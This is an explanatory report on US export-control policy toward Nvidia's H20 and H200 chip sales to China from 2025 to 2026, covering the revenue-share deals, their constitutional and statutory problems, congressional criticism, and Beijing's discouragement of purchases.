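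### Keeping Chinese developers on American technology

Lutnick also said on CNBC that Washington wanted to sell China enough chips that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". This was the case Huang had made to Trump, stated more bluntly than Huang would have stated it.

The idea depends on how hard it is to switch software. AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to CANN, Huawei's alternative, means rewriting and retesting them. Developers who switch help Huawei find and fix faults in CANN, which makes switching easier for other firms and eventually for customers in other countries.

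Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* has a fuller version of Lutnick's remarks, in which he said that China was "more than capable of building their own" chips and that America should "keep one step ahead of what they can build". This is close to Moolenaar's floating benchmark, since both men would let Nvidia sell China something a little better than the local product. They disagreed over how much better it should be. The H20 had less processing power than a single 910C and modestly more bandwidth, so it came close to meeting Moolenaar's standard. He could answer that he meant chips available "at a relevant scale", and Huawei had too few.

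Moolenaar also objected that America would gain little from supplying the hardware if the world then adopted Chinese models trained on it, and that companies such as DeepSeek were giving their models away to win users. That outcome would matter more to a government that wants American models to lead than to a company that sells chips.

The evidence on "addiction" is mixed. In July 2025 Quartz reported that nearly 40 recently announced Chinese data-centre projects would use more than 115,000 high-end Nvidia chips, often from stockpiles or intermediaries. Chinese developers evidently valued CUDA enough to seek out chips that Washington had barred, which suggests that their attachment was real but could survive for a while without H20 sales. By 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* found that Huawei's CANN still lagged CUDA badly, yet Nvidia's hold on the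 Chinese market had weakened considerably. Nvidia's better software was not enough to keep the market after Washington interrupted the supply and Beijing discouraged purchases.

### Export controls as a bargaining chip

The administration had restricted the H20 in April as a security risk, but in July Lutnick and Bessent said the chip had been part of the trade talks over rare earths. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks argued that either the government was now letting China buy a dangerous chip, or it had imposed the restriction to gain leverage and Kessler had misinformed Congress in June, when he testified that such decisions rested on security and foreign policy.

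They also cited a New York Times report that Trump had made the decision by the end of his hour-long meeting with Huang. If so, they wrote, Trump had not consulted the departments that normally review such exports. Bessent defended the decision by saying that each side had things the other wanted and that the United States had come out "in a very good place".

The former officials warned that giving way on the H20 might encourage China to ask for more. Five months later, Trump approved sales of the H200 to China, a chip with over six times the H20's processing power. This fits their warning but does not show that the first decision led to the second.

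### Positions by December 2026

In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Huang repeated his main argument that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, which answers the complaint about factory capacity. Under questioning, he said that American companies should be free to sell older generations abroad if the government allows it. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called that "totally unacceptable".

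Huang did concede some points. He said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, and he admitted that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. Nvidia had appointed a chief compliance officer and introduced technology to help locate its chips. Two days earlier, in his House interview, he had accepted the need for strong licensing rules on advanced chips, according to the Select Committee on the CCP. The White House told Newsweek that its policy had been "very consistent" and that the most advanced chips must go to American innovators, which leaves room for selling less advanced ones to China.

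The critics had not softened either. Feith, one of the twenty signatories, was still defending the controls in 2026. He said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and credited export controls with helping to widen the gap. At the hearing, Warren accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

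But their attention had shifted from licensed sales to smuggling and to Chinese companies using American chips remotely in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. A ban on the H20 would have done little about either. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) had argued in April that a growing grey market and more efficient algorithms had already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. It recommended combining export controls with other limits, such as thresholds on the computing power available for training.

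Moolenaar drew the opposite conclusion and wanted the controls written into law. He called Huang "very naive about the challenge we face from China" in a statement the House Select Committee on the CCP issued after the House interview (*Moolenaar*, 2026). Three days later, he and Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chairman, urged Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year.

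## The 15 percent revenue share and the sales that followed

### The deal of August 2025

More than three weeks after Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences, the company still had none. Huang went back to the White House on Wednesday 6 August 2025. By Friday the Commerce Department had started issuing H20 licences, according to StratNews Global's *US Clears Nvidia Chip Exports To China After CEO Meets Trump*, which drew on Reuters reporting. It was unclear how many licences the department had issued, which customers they covered or how much the shipments were worth.

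Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales to China, Nvidia on the H20 and AMD on the MI308. The agreement became public over the weekend, and Trump confirmed it on Monday 11 August. He told reporters that he had asked Huang for 20 percent in return for his approval and that Huang had negotiated him down to 15. He said the money was for the country, not for himself. The negotiation probably took place on 6 August, since the licences followed within two days.

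Nvidia had not mentioned a payment when it announced the assurance in July. Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst at the Futurum Group, thought the government had already made its decision in the trade talks and added the share afterwards as an "opportunity to raise government revenue". Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, quotes Wang and other analysts who regarded the deal as a one-off. But two days after Trump's announcement, Treasury Secretary Bessent asked on Bloomberg Television, "Now that we have the model and the beta test, why not expand it?"

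### The legal problem

Article I, Section 9 of the US Constitution bans taxes on exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The government may still charge exporters for a service, and the Supreme Court explained the difference in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998). Exporters had been paying a harbour maintenance charge of 0.125 percent of their cargo's value. The government called it a user fee, but the court ruled unanimously that it was a tax, because a cargo's value does not reliably indicate how much a ship uses a port.

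A 15 percent share of chip revenue also does not depend on how much work a licence application takes to review. The government would collect $150,000 on a $1 million order and $150 million on a $1 billion order, though the second application would hardly take a thousand times as much work.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the licensing system, is a further obstacle. It prohibits any fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application, even a modest charge that would pass the Supreme Court's test.

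The White House had no ready answer. Its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said on 12 August that the Commerce Department was still ironing out the legality and the mechanics of the deal. Government lawyers would have had at least three arguments to try:

- The companies agreed to pay, and a voluntary payment is not a tax. Trump's own account weakens this argument, since he described the money as his condition for approving the sales.
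- An H20 that goes straight from TSMC in Taiwan to China never leaves an American state, so the constitutional ban may not cover it. This is probably the best of the three, but it does nothing about the 2018 statute.
- The payment falls due when Nvidia sells a chip, after the department has finished with the application, so it is not a fee for processing one. A court would have to overlook the fact that the licence depended on the promise to pay.

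Nvidia thought the charge was unlawful. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, said in an interview under oath on 2 December 2026, the day after Huang's, that the administration expected 15 percent of H20 revenue from China, and that Nvidia believed both the 2018 act and the Constitution barred export fees. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026) covers the transcript. Bardella (2026), a former adviser to the House Oversight Committee, summarises the testimony with page references in a commentary, *THE AGENDA*.

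Nvidia did not take that position publicly when Trump announced the deal. It had waited four months for the licences, and suing the department that issues them would have put the licences at risk.

### Putting a price on a security rule

Most critics in Congress worried less about the constitutional point than about the deal's effect on export controls. Moolenaar warned against a precedent that "incentivizes the government to grant licenses" for technology that would improve China's AI. Krishnamoorthi said that putting a price on security concerns showed China and America's allies that US principles were "negotiable for the right fee".

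Moolenaar was worried about the incentive the revenue share creates. Licensing officers are supposed to refuse a sale when the risk is too high, but under this arrangement each refusal costs the Treasury money, and the most powerful chips bring in the most because they are usually the most expensive. The payment also doesn't reduce the risk, since an H20 in a Chinese data centre can do the same work whether or not the US government has received 15 percent of its price.

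Jennifer Lind, an international relations specialist at Dartmouth College, went further, telling Fortune that the deal suggested "political whim and personalist politics", rather than careful judgements about Chinese military power, were deciding what American companies could export. She called this "ruinous for a functioning export control regime".

The administration replied that the sales posed little security risk. Trump called the H20 obsolete, and Bessent said the greater danger was a "digital Belt and Road", in which Huawei would equip other countries much as Chinese construction firms had built their ports and railways. If the H20 was harmless, or if selling it helped the United States, taking a share of the proceeds did not compromise security. But the same reasoning supported lifting the restriction altogether, and the administration kept it in place.

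Chris Miller, who wrote the semiconductor history *Chip War*, expected a backlash from Congress, the press and the bureaucracy to discourage any further loosening. The backlash came, but within four months Trump had still approved sales of a much stronger chip, for a higher percentage of the revenue. Bessent had called the deal a model, which proved more accurate than the analysts' view that it was a one-off.

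### What Nvidia sold, and what it paid

When Nvidia reported its next results on 27 August, Colette Kress, the finance chief, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement". Nvidia also warned in its quarterly filing that any request for a share of revenue could lead to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*).

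Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter to 27 July, which ended before the government issued the first licences. It also left H20 sales to China out of its forecast for the next quarter, though Kress said they could bring in as much as $5 billion if "geopolitical issues" eased. The government's 15 percent share of that would have been $750 million.

In November, Kress told investors that H20 sales in the quarter to 26 October had come to about $50 million, and that large orders had never materialised. Even if Nvidia made all of those sales under the licences, the most the government could have received was

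15 percent × $50 million = $7.5 million.

The government's 15 percent share of $50 million in H20 sales would be $7.5 million, a hundredth of its share had sales reached Kress's upper figure of $5 billion. At the $12,000 a chip used in estimates of Chinese orders before April, $50 million buys about 4,200 H20s, compared with the 1.3 million that Chinese firms had reportedly ordered. Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter was $57 billion. The company assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast for the following quarter, so later H20 sales were probably small too. Another $50 million in sales would have raised the government's share to only $15 million.

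According to Bardella, Teter testified that Nvidia had disclosed the 15 percent expectation in its filings but had paid the government nothing. This fits the company's position in August 2025, when it said officials expected the share but did not call it a debt. Huang could agree to a percentage in the Oval Office at little cost to Nvidia, since there would have been no rule governing the payment and hardly any revenue to share.

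AMD had more at stake, having reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025. A 15 percent share of that would be $58.5 million. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had said in December that the company was prepared to pay it.

### Why Chinese companies did not buy

Nvidia needed China's acceptance as well as Washington's permission. On 31 July 2025, a week before Huang's second White House meeting, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator was concerned about "backdoors", hidden features that would let someone remotely control a chip or take data from it.

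The suspicion stemmed from American proposals to track exported chips. Members of Congress had proposed catching smugglers by requiring exported AI chips to report their location, and Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, had suggested something similar. Chinese officials could reasonably ask what else such a chip might do. But the proposals concerned future chips, and the regulator published no evidence that the H20 contained such a feature. Nvidia replied that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and back doors".

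Chinese pressure against buying the H20 grew after the revenue share became public. On 10 August a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said the chip was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, and that consumers could choose not to buy it. Two days later Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had advised companies against using Nvidia's chips, particularly for government-related work. The Financial Times later reported that officials had stepped up their efforts partly because Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had insulted them.

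Wang told Gordon that companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up Moonshot "really need those chips" and that government guidelines would not stop them from buying. The orders before April had shown that he was right about the demand. But large Chinese technology companies depend on the government for much besides chips, so official guidance can be hard for them to ignore even when it is not a formal ban.

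News reports on 21 and 22 August said that Nvidia had told suppliers including Samsung (memory) and Amkor (packaging) to suspend work on the H20. Huang said in Taiwan that Nvidia constantly managed its supply chain to suit market conditions, and that the security questions had surprised him. The company already had a large stock of H20s left over from April, so the halt was more a sign of weak demand than a cause of the low sales.

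In September the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had also told big technology firms to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. This makes it less likely that a specific fault in the H20 was the real concern. Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese processors, and it had reason to wait for a better chip, since Trump had said on 11 August that he might allow a reduced version of the more powerful Blackwell. Any of these motives would explain the refusal, and all of them may have played a part.

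By October Huang was saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Ma (2025), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, quotes him as unable to "imagine any policymaker thinking that that's a good idea". He meant American policymakers, and years of American export controls had certainly caused much of the decline. But by then Nvidia had held licences to sell the H20 for two months, and the Chinese government was discouraging customers from buying the chip.

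### The H200 at 25 percent

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to vetted Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. Officials gave this payment a firmer legal basis in January 2026, when the Commerce Department published licensing conditions that included testing the chips in the United States, and Trump imposed a 25 percent import duty on certain advanced chips, including the H200. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States on its way to China, and the government can charge the duty when it arrives.

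The Constitution allows import duties. However, Trump exempted chips for American data centres, so the duty falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported, and a challenger could argue that it is a disguised export tax. Huang may have helped such a challenger in his House interview. According to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, he described the 25 percent as a licensing fee for inspecting the technology, which is close to what the 2018 act prohibits.

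The bargaining with Trump that Huang described under oath, from 50 percent down to 25, almost certainly concerned the H200, because only the H200 deal ended at 25. The August talks, as Trump described them, opened at 20 percent and ended at 15. Cameron connects Huang's figures with the H200, and so did Gregory Meeks, who questioned Huang, according to Davis (2026) in *Huang Told Congress Trump Sought a Cut of Nvidia's China Chip Sales*. The summary of The Information's *Huang Says Trump Asked for 50% of Nvidia China Chip Sales* does not name a chip, and VnExpress' *Jensen Huang* (2026) presents the exchange as an answer about the previous year's revenue-sharing deal, which could mean August or December.

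Teter's evidence also suggests that the higher rate was meant to raise revenue. He testified that Trump had asked Huang how different percentages would affect sales, and that the stated reason for the H200 payment was to bring more money into the Treasury, according to Bardella.

Huang told Meeks that Nvidia would have struggled to make a profit at 50 percent. He agreed that the demand was unusual but would not say whether it was appropriate. He said Nvidia would comply if the government adopted the charge through proper procedures and applied it to the whole industry, a condition that the informal H20 arrangement with two companies had not met. He also called the chance to compete in China "a big gift" and valued the market Nvidia had left at about $100 billion a year, twice the figure he had given in August 2025. He said Nvidia would also pay the same 25 percent on Blackwell chips if the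 government asked for it.

Meeks also said that the White House had solicited a $25 million donation from Nvidia for Trump's new ballroom some months before the H200 approval. Teter testified that he did not know of any solicitation. The timing gave critics another reason to say that access was for sale, though it does not show that the donation influenced the decision.

The H200 licences, like those for the H20, led to few sales. Files that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026 showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms. The committee said the buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated Chinese military companies. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, had said in mid-July that deliveries were very limited, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1%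 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026).

Nvidia shipped the first H200s to China in the quarter to 26 July 2026. According to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026), they brought in less than 1 percent of the company's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, or under $890 million. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that would be fewer than 36,000 chips, about 6 percent of the number licensed by November. A 25 percent share of the revenue would be at most about $220 million, which is far more than the H20 could have yielded but small for a company of Nvidia's size.

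Beijing was again part of the reason. Chinese officials first blocked H200 imports and then allowed only small quantities, BigGo Finance reported, and Nvidia wrote down $400 million of excess H200 stock. The company forecast revenue of $108 billion for the following quarter, assuming none from data-centre computing in China.
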